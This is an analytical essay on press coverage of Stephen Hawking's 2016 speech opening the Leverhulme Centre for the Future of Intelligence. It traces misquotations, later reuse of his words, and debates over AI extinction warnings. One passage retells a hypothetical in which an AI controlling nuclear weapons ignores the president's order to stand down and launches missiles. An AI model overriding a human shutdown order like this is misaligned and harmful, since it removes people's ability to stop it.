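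Press reports also exaggerated Hawking's hopes for AI. He had said that "perhaps" AI would help to undo "some of the damage" that industrialisation did to the natural world. Cellan-Jones reported this as "the conquest of climate change", and VICE News as help with tackling climate change. Hawking did not mention climate change, and although it is a fair example of the damage, conquering it is much more than undoing some of it. The Independent, which had written of the greatest disaster in human history, also made Hawking sound more optimistic than he was. It removed "Perhaps" from inside the quotation marks, so that he appeared to promise that "we will be able to" repair the damage. AI Business then copied the altered quotation.

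The American International Business Times changed Hawking's "biggest event" in the history of civilisation to the "greatest". The new word sounds like praise, while Hawking's could also describe a catastrophe.

RT's change was more serious. Hawking had warned of autonomous weapons and of new ways "for the few to oppress the many". RT left out "the few" and reported a prediction that robots could develop the weapons, or new methods to "oppress the many". This made a warning about misuse into a story about machines turning on everyone.

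Two reports also made Boden seem to promise protection against an AI takeover, which she was not worried about. She had said that CFI aimed to pre-empt the dangers of trusting limited systems too much. Futurism quoted her on CFI's aim without saying which dangers she meant, right after Hawking's statement that AI could develop a will of its own. PACE Today put the same quotation after the fear that AI systems might evolve in unwelcome directions.

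*Stephen Hawking says most of our history is «the history of stupidity»*, posted on an education site on 28 October, reproduced ScienceAlert's article, MacDonald (2016), and added a Spanish summary that introduced more errors. The summary turned the best or worst thing "ever" to happen to humanity into something that *never* happens to it, and attributed to Hawking MacDonald's own remark that people keep repeating their mistakes. Chinese readers had a better source in a 30 October article on Tencent Cloud (2016), which reproduced the transcript in English and listed the Cambridge release among its sources.

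### Was he alarmed or reassured?

Reporters also disagreed about whether Hawking had changed his mind. The American International Business Times described him as "far more optimistic" than before, while its British sister title described him as "really worried". Silicon UK thought he had mellowed. Seven of the fifteen reports mentioned his 2014 BBC interview about the end of the human race, which made the speech seem mild by comparison. They did not compare the speech with his newspaper article from the same year, which described the same two outcomes in nearly the same words.

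Cellan-Jones also drew his main point from the comparison with 2014. He wrote that Hawking, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and the other "prophets of AI doom" had wanted to get the world thinking and bring other voices into the debate, and that the centre's opening was evidence that they had succeeded. He took their warnings less seriously. He joked that CFI had an easy mission, to find out "whether AI is going to kill us or not", then asked whether a driverless car should protect its passengers or pedestrians, and whether robot carers would dehumanise old people. He concluded that the question about carers was "rather more urgent than the threat from some future Terminator".

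That is a reasonable view of urgency, but it doesn't settle how to divide a research budget, and CFI had already planned to study both kinds of problem.

Five of the fifteen reports mentioned the Terminator, the killer machine of the 1984 film and its sequels. Price acknowledged that week a failure to get rid of the "terminator" meme. AFP said the centre would look into "'Terminator' style military droids", and International Business Times UK described AI in conflict with humans "Terminator style". Shortlist and Cellan-Jones also used the name. ScienceAlert reported that CSER offered courses in "Terminator Studies", mistaking a tabloid joke about the centre for a real course.

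Calum Chace, who writes about the future of AI, thought the Terminator image had been useful but should now be dropped. Chace (2016), in *The hawking recursion*, credits the earlier warnings by Hawking, Musk and Gates with alerting "thinking people everywhere" to the progress of AI. Newspapers then filled up with pictures of the Terminator, in what he calls the "Great Robot Freak-Out of 2015". When Hawking repeated his remarks at the launch, Chace went on Sky News to offer some balance. He worried that exaggerated fear makes sensible researchers cringe, and that they may respond by understating the real risks or, like senior people at Google, by not talking about them at all. If they do, the public may not hear from the people best placed to judge whether such warnings are true.

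The Conversation's *Will AI spell the end of humanity?* was more hostile, arguing that the fear served the people who spread it. In its account, technology leaders enjoyed seeing themselves as gods who could either extinguish humanity or make it immortal, while talk of an "existential threat" brought academics "generous funding" and a chance to mix with the technology elite. It also argued that the program that won at Go only refined techniques from the 1980s, and that the real dangers of AI were economic and social.

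The article's point about incentives is fair, since Hawking was speaking at the opening of a £10 million centre that had grown out of an institute he advised. But a motive for making a claim is not evidence that the claim is false, and the rest of the article undermines its own conclusion. To show that AI is more likely to fail through incompetence than malice, it describes a system in charge of the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. A reactor melts down, and the system infers a Soviet attack. The president orders it to stand down, but it takes his shaky voice as a sign of coercion and launches the missiles. Humanity ends because the system followed its programming and ignored an order to stop. This example is hard to reconcile with the article's description of killer robots as "fanciful". The article also says that machines may be better than people at "every possible job", which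 refinements from the 1980s seem unlikely to achieve.

### Attention and distortion

Hawking and Boden spoke about the same subject on the same evening, and she had worked in AI for more than fifty years. Only three of the fifteen reports quoted her (the BBC, AFP and Futurism), and only Cellan-Jones told readers that she disagreed with Hawking about the pace of progress. Hawking's vivid language may partly explain the difference, but he was also far more famous, and Boden might have received less space even if she had made equally dramatic predictions. Shortlist told its readers that when he talks about technology, "you listen", and the NZ Herald ended its report with a list of his sayings on other matters, including his favourite superhero.

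Thirteen of the fifteen reports mentioned autonomous weapons, and most included the oppression of the many by the few. Hawking had put the near and distant dangers in one short paragraph, so journalists who wanted the frightening line about a machine's will found the others next to it. The coverage gives little support to the argument by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, that journalism about extinction diverts attention from present problems such as discrimination, though the case that the warnings distorted public understanding depends on more than one evening's headlines.

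Such stories were not typical of AI coverage in the press either. In 2018, Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate*. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Journalists often repeated companies' claims about what AI could do and gave little space to disputes about its effects.

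The fifteen reports all concern one speech that contained a warning, so they can't show that the press as a whole was alarmist. The study, which began two years after the speech and covered AI news in general, is good evidence that it was not. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* also cites a review of thirty studies which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in most of them. The Conversation was therefore right to suspect that industry shaped the public's idea of AI, but it did so mostly through product news rather than predictions of doom.

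This background strengthens the case for a vivid warning, since a more measured one would have had to compete with a steady supply of cheerful announcements. But it does not fully answer Chace's worry. Nielsen reports that many computer scientists complain in private of relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots". Their irritation is real, although the coverage they describe doesn't match what researchers have measured. Chace feared that such irritation would lead scientists to play down the risks, but neither he nor Nielsen offers data on whether it did.

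## How later accounts quote, use or omit the speech

CFI quotes Hawking twice on its own website, and neither quotation is what he said at the launch.

In September 2025, the home page of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, listed four endorsements, with Hawking's above those of Boden, Price and Ghahramani. In his, Hawking says that CFI's research "will be crucial", the wording the university had sent out the day before the speech. CFI gives no date or occasion for the quotation, so a visitor can't tell that Hawking gave a speech.

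The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence did name the occasion on its "About" page in the same month, writing that at the 2016 launch Hawking had called AI "likely to be" either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to us, "so there's huge value in getting it right". That sentence is not in the transcript. Hawking wrote it on Reddit in October 2015, a year before the launch. The university then used it to announce the centre's grant, so somebody at the centre may have found it in old publicity and assumed it came from the speech.

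The mistake makes Hawking sound more cautious than he was that evening, because it replaces "will" with "likely". It also changes his subject from human-level AI to AI in general, and the sentence now introduces a research programme that includes automated warfare, consciousness, feminist AI, injustice and the natural environment. Still, the older line would suit CFI, because "huge value in getting it right" is a better reason to fund research than a flat prediction of triumph or disaster.

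The centre has also changed since 2016. It now names Imperial College and Berkeley as its partners but not Oxford. Its new executive director, Rachel Adams, said when she took the post that CFI had "set the global standard" for research on the societal impacts of AI, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*.

CSER, for its part, thanked Hawking after his death for support between 2011 and 2015, a period that ends before the launch.

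CFI's tenth anniversary does not seem to have revived interest in the speech either. In October 2025 CFI helped organise two days of events at King's College, Cambridge, for the 75th anniversary of the paper in which Alan Turing proposed his test of machine intelligence (King's E-Lab's *The Next Turing Tests* (2025)). A general web search finds no retrospective for CFI's own anniversary a year later. Such a search could miss a dinner or a newsletter, but there was no prominent public commemoration.

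### Lisbon and the last book

Hawking took much of his November 2017 address to the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, from the Cambridge speech. He repeated his hope of undoing some of the damage of industrialisation, and his warnings about autonomous weapons and new ways for the few to oppress the many.

In Lisbon, a year after he had made the best-or-worst claim most strongly, Hawking changed "will" to "could". He said that success in creating effective AI could be the biggest event in the history of our civilisation, or the worst, and that we just don't know. He also said that AI might help us infinitely, destroy us, or ignore us and leave us on the sidelines. The launch speech doesn't mention being ignored, which would be bad but not extinction, so adding it partly answers the objection that Hawking had left no room for anything between the extremes.

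The economic warning also became milder. Hawking said at the launch that AI "will" bring great disruption to the economy, but in Lisbon he said only that it could. He called himself an optimist and asked developers to identify the dangers and prepare for them well in advance.

*Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published in October 2018, seven months after Hawking's death, draws on his archive of speeches, interviews and essays. Its chapter on AI opens with an idea from the launch speech, that intelligence is central to being human and has produced everything civilisation has to offer. But Hawking changes the argument about brains and computers. He starts from the view that an earthworm's brain does not work in a significantly different way from a computer, and adds that, given evolution, there can be no qualitative difference between a worm's brain and a person's. He concludes that computers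 can in principle match human intelligence or improve on it.

"No qualitative difference" is clearer than the 2016 wording because it leaves room for a difference of degree. "No deep difference" in achievement did not obviously do so. The new wording won't persuade anyone who shares Penrose's view.

In the same chapter, Hawking says that the arrival of *superintelligent* AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. In the launch speech, he said only "powerful" AI. He then repeats his explanation from Reddit that the risk is competence, not malice, and his example of the flooded anthill. The book is a better source for Hawking's considered view because, unlike the speech, it specifies the kind of AI he means and explains how it could do harm.

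These later and better versions have mostly not displaced the 2016 one in the accounts that follow. Most writers who mention Hawking's views on AI cite his BBC interview of December 2014.

### Galanos and the question of authority

Historians and sociologists might use the speech differently from journalists. Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, studies public figures whose eminence in one field gives weight to what they say about another. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2018) presents a chronology of public warnings about AI from 2014 to 2018 and follows the statements of these "expanding experts" through the press and into government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. In Galanos's view, their knowledge of AI "remains questionable", and people who did have such knowledge were largely absent from the debate. The study recommends bringing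 AI experts into policymaking.

It also recommends studying the networks that connect famous individuals with the new risk research institutes. Hawking, who advised CSER and then opened its offshoot, the Leverhulme Centre, would make a good first case.

Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on documents and interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain, quotes the speech's best-or-worst sentence word for word. The thesis takes the quotation from RT's report, whose headline was about robots being the worst thing ever. Galanos does not mention the launch or CFI in that passage and classes the sentence among "negative statements", although half of it is about the best thing ever to happen to humanity. This classification seems to reflect RT's headline more than the full quotation.

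Galanos notices, as the reporters did not, that the contrast in Hawking's sentence dates in substance from at least 1950. That year the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, called the new industrial revolution a "two-edged sword" that might benefit humanity if humanity survived long enough. For Galanos the important change is in who was speaking, because Wiener had helped to create the technology he was warning about, while Hawking was an outsider.

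Outsiders drew attention to AI. In *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords*, Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, thought that "dire predictions" in the press by high-profile commentators had done as much for interest in AI as cheap computing and better methods.

An effect on policy is harder to show. Galanos reports that proposals for regulating AI and robotics in 2016 often cited Hawking's name, but officials might have written the same proposals without him. Galanos's thesis also describes another possible cause, an Oxford study of how many jobs computers could take over, which circulated from 2013 and which policymakers used to justify regulation. The timing makes it less likely that this speech affected policy, since the White House and the House of Commons science committee both published major reports on AI on 12 October 2016, a week before Hawking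 spoke.

Even if prestigious commentators did prompt governments to regulate AI, the rules that governments later drafted don't closely match Hawking's warning either. In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission defined an AI system as software that produces content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". This definition covers several kinds of misuse but not a machine with "a will of its own". Galanos concludes that governments came to see AI as a narrow technical field with little connection to the old ambition of replicating intelligence.

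Galanos even suggests that the warnings helped AI, drawing on a finding from marketing research that bad publicity can increase sales of a little-known product because more people hear of it. The thesis has no data on AI to support this analogy, and the field's technical successes in those years would have attracted investors anyway.

The obvious reply to Galanos is that an AI expert had endorsed the same argument, whatever Hawking himself knew about the field. Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, had also signed the 2014 article that supplied much of the speech.

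The reply counts against the charge that the argument was a physicist's fancy. It doesn't show that most experts agreed with the argument, and in 2016 many did not. It also doesn't answer Galanos's complaint about public debate, because newspapers quoted the joint article's ideas under Hawking's name and seldom went to Russell for them, just as most of them left Boden out of their coverage of the launch.

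Expertise in AI is a less reliable guide to its future than Galanos's recommendation suggests, and the thesis has good examples of this. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took almost forty years to come true. Boden complained in 1985 that sensational reporting was partly due to "ill-judged remarks from the AI community itself". Many of the specialists Galanos interviewed admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding, though they thought hype could harm their research.

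Galanos uses the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's model of the "certainty trough" to explain why some people sound so sure about a technology. In this model, people with partial knowledge tend to be the most confident, while those who know the technology very well and those who know almost nothing about it are aware of how uncertain it is. Hawking fits the model only partly, because he was certain that the outcome of AI would be extreme but said he did not know which extreme it would be.

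In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He says that well-qualified commentators on AI break this rule, although they "should certainly know better". On this view, a person can warn of catastrophe without showing that it is likely, but anyone who dismisses the warning has to show that it is very unlikely, which takes more than a good publication record in AI.

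Price had directed the centre that Hawking opened, and his rule suits it rather well. The rule is still sound, but it requires at least a rough estimate of the probability. Prestige can get a risk onto the agenda, but estimating the size of that risk takes people who understand the machines.

In a later lecture, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos examined "existential risk" itself as a term that particular social groups have shaped. That may well explain how the idea spread, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong.

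### Think tanks, Parliament and encyclopedias

Writers on policy seem to prefer Hawking's earlier remarks to the 2016 speech. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020), a discussion paper from the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, appeared four years after the launch but cites the BBC interview of 2 December 2014 for his views. It refers readers to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for a fuller account of them, although the ideas in that book are mainly Bostrom's.

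In the British Parliament, the chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights opened a session on AI with something "the late Stephen Hawking once said". This appears to be the remark from the same BBC interview that once humans develop AI, it will take off on its own. The chair also asked the witnesses whether to face the future with "apocalyptic apprehension" or an "unbridled welcome". The question resembles the speech's best-or-worst sentence, but the chair did not attribute it to the speech. A search of parliamentary records found this session and no reference to the launch speech, but in an archive that size, one search may have missed a member quoting it in a debate.

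Encyclopedia entries omit the speech, even when they mention Hawking. An older version of the online article *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* names him, with Bill Gates and Elon Musk, among the public figures who popularised concern about superintelligence in the 2010s. The entry on CFI, as it stood in September 2026, covers the centre's funding, programmes and directors, and a competition that gave AI systems tests designed for animals. It does not mention the speech or Hawking. The entry on CSER includes the Puerto Rico conference and the open letter of 2015, and describes CFI as CSER's first spin-off without mentioning Hawking.

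This is not so strange, because a historian can trace what came of the open letter's signatures, its agenda and the grants programme that followed it. Nobody has shown that anything came of the speech, and CFI already had its money when Hawking spoke.

### The warning that keeps coming back

The press has revived Hawking's warnings at least twice since 2025. When disturbing videos of him circulated online in October 2025, the British entertainment site LADbible called him "remarkably prescient". LADbible's *Stephen Hawking's warning about AI before he died* presents his fear that AI would "replace humans altogether" as his final warning and adds the BBC line about full artificial intelligence. He had expressed the fear of replacement to Wired in late 2017.

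The second revival was much bigger news, though not because of Hawking. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post had over 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Axios wrote that it became "vastly more explosive" when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly joined the discussion.

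Bored Panda's *Stephen Hawking's 2014 Warning About AI Resurfaces* paired the resignation with the BBC interview, in which Hawking said "slow biological evolution" would leave humans unable to keep up. The site also linked to a report that the broadcaster Piers Morgan had invoked Hawking. It gave Hawking's final message as a call in *Brief Answers* for strict control of AI, while LADbible had named a different one. It also described a 2015 open letter from Hawking and about a thousand researchers as a letter to the United Nations. This appears to be the July 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, which was not addressed to the UN.

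| Account | Hawking's words or point | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon Council, 2020 | His views on the danger of AI | BBC interview, December 2014 |
| Galanos, 2023 | "either the best, or the worst thing" | Launch speech, through RT |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, home page, 2025 | "either the best or the worst thing" | University notice, 18 October 2016 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, "About" page, 2025 | "huge value in getting it right" | Reddit answers, October 2015 |
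| LADbible, 2025 | AI may "replace humans altogether" | Wired, 2017, with the BBC interview |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | AI will take off on its own | Apparently the BBC interview |
| Bored Panda, 2026 | Humans could not keep pace | BBC interview |

Galanos quotes what Hawking said at the launch and does not mention the launch. CFI mentions the launch and quotes something else.

The BBC remark is useful to journalists because it is short, needs no context and contains a prediction that events can seem to confirm. When a researcher resigns over the danger of extinction, an editor can quote "the end of the human race" beside the news and call Hawking prescient. His more balanced best-or-worst sentence is harder to reuse this way, because neither a resignation nor a cure for a disease would show which of the two we are getting.

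Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that people had been saying similar things long before Coxon. Coxon had worked at both companies he accused, and Hubinger was still at one of them. They had the direct knowledge of AI that Galanos found missing from the warnings of 2014 to 2018, and like Wiener, they were talking about machines that they and their colleagues were building. Bored Panda still introduced the subject with "people much smarter than us, like Stephen Hawking", before mentioning Coxon.
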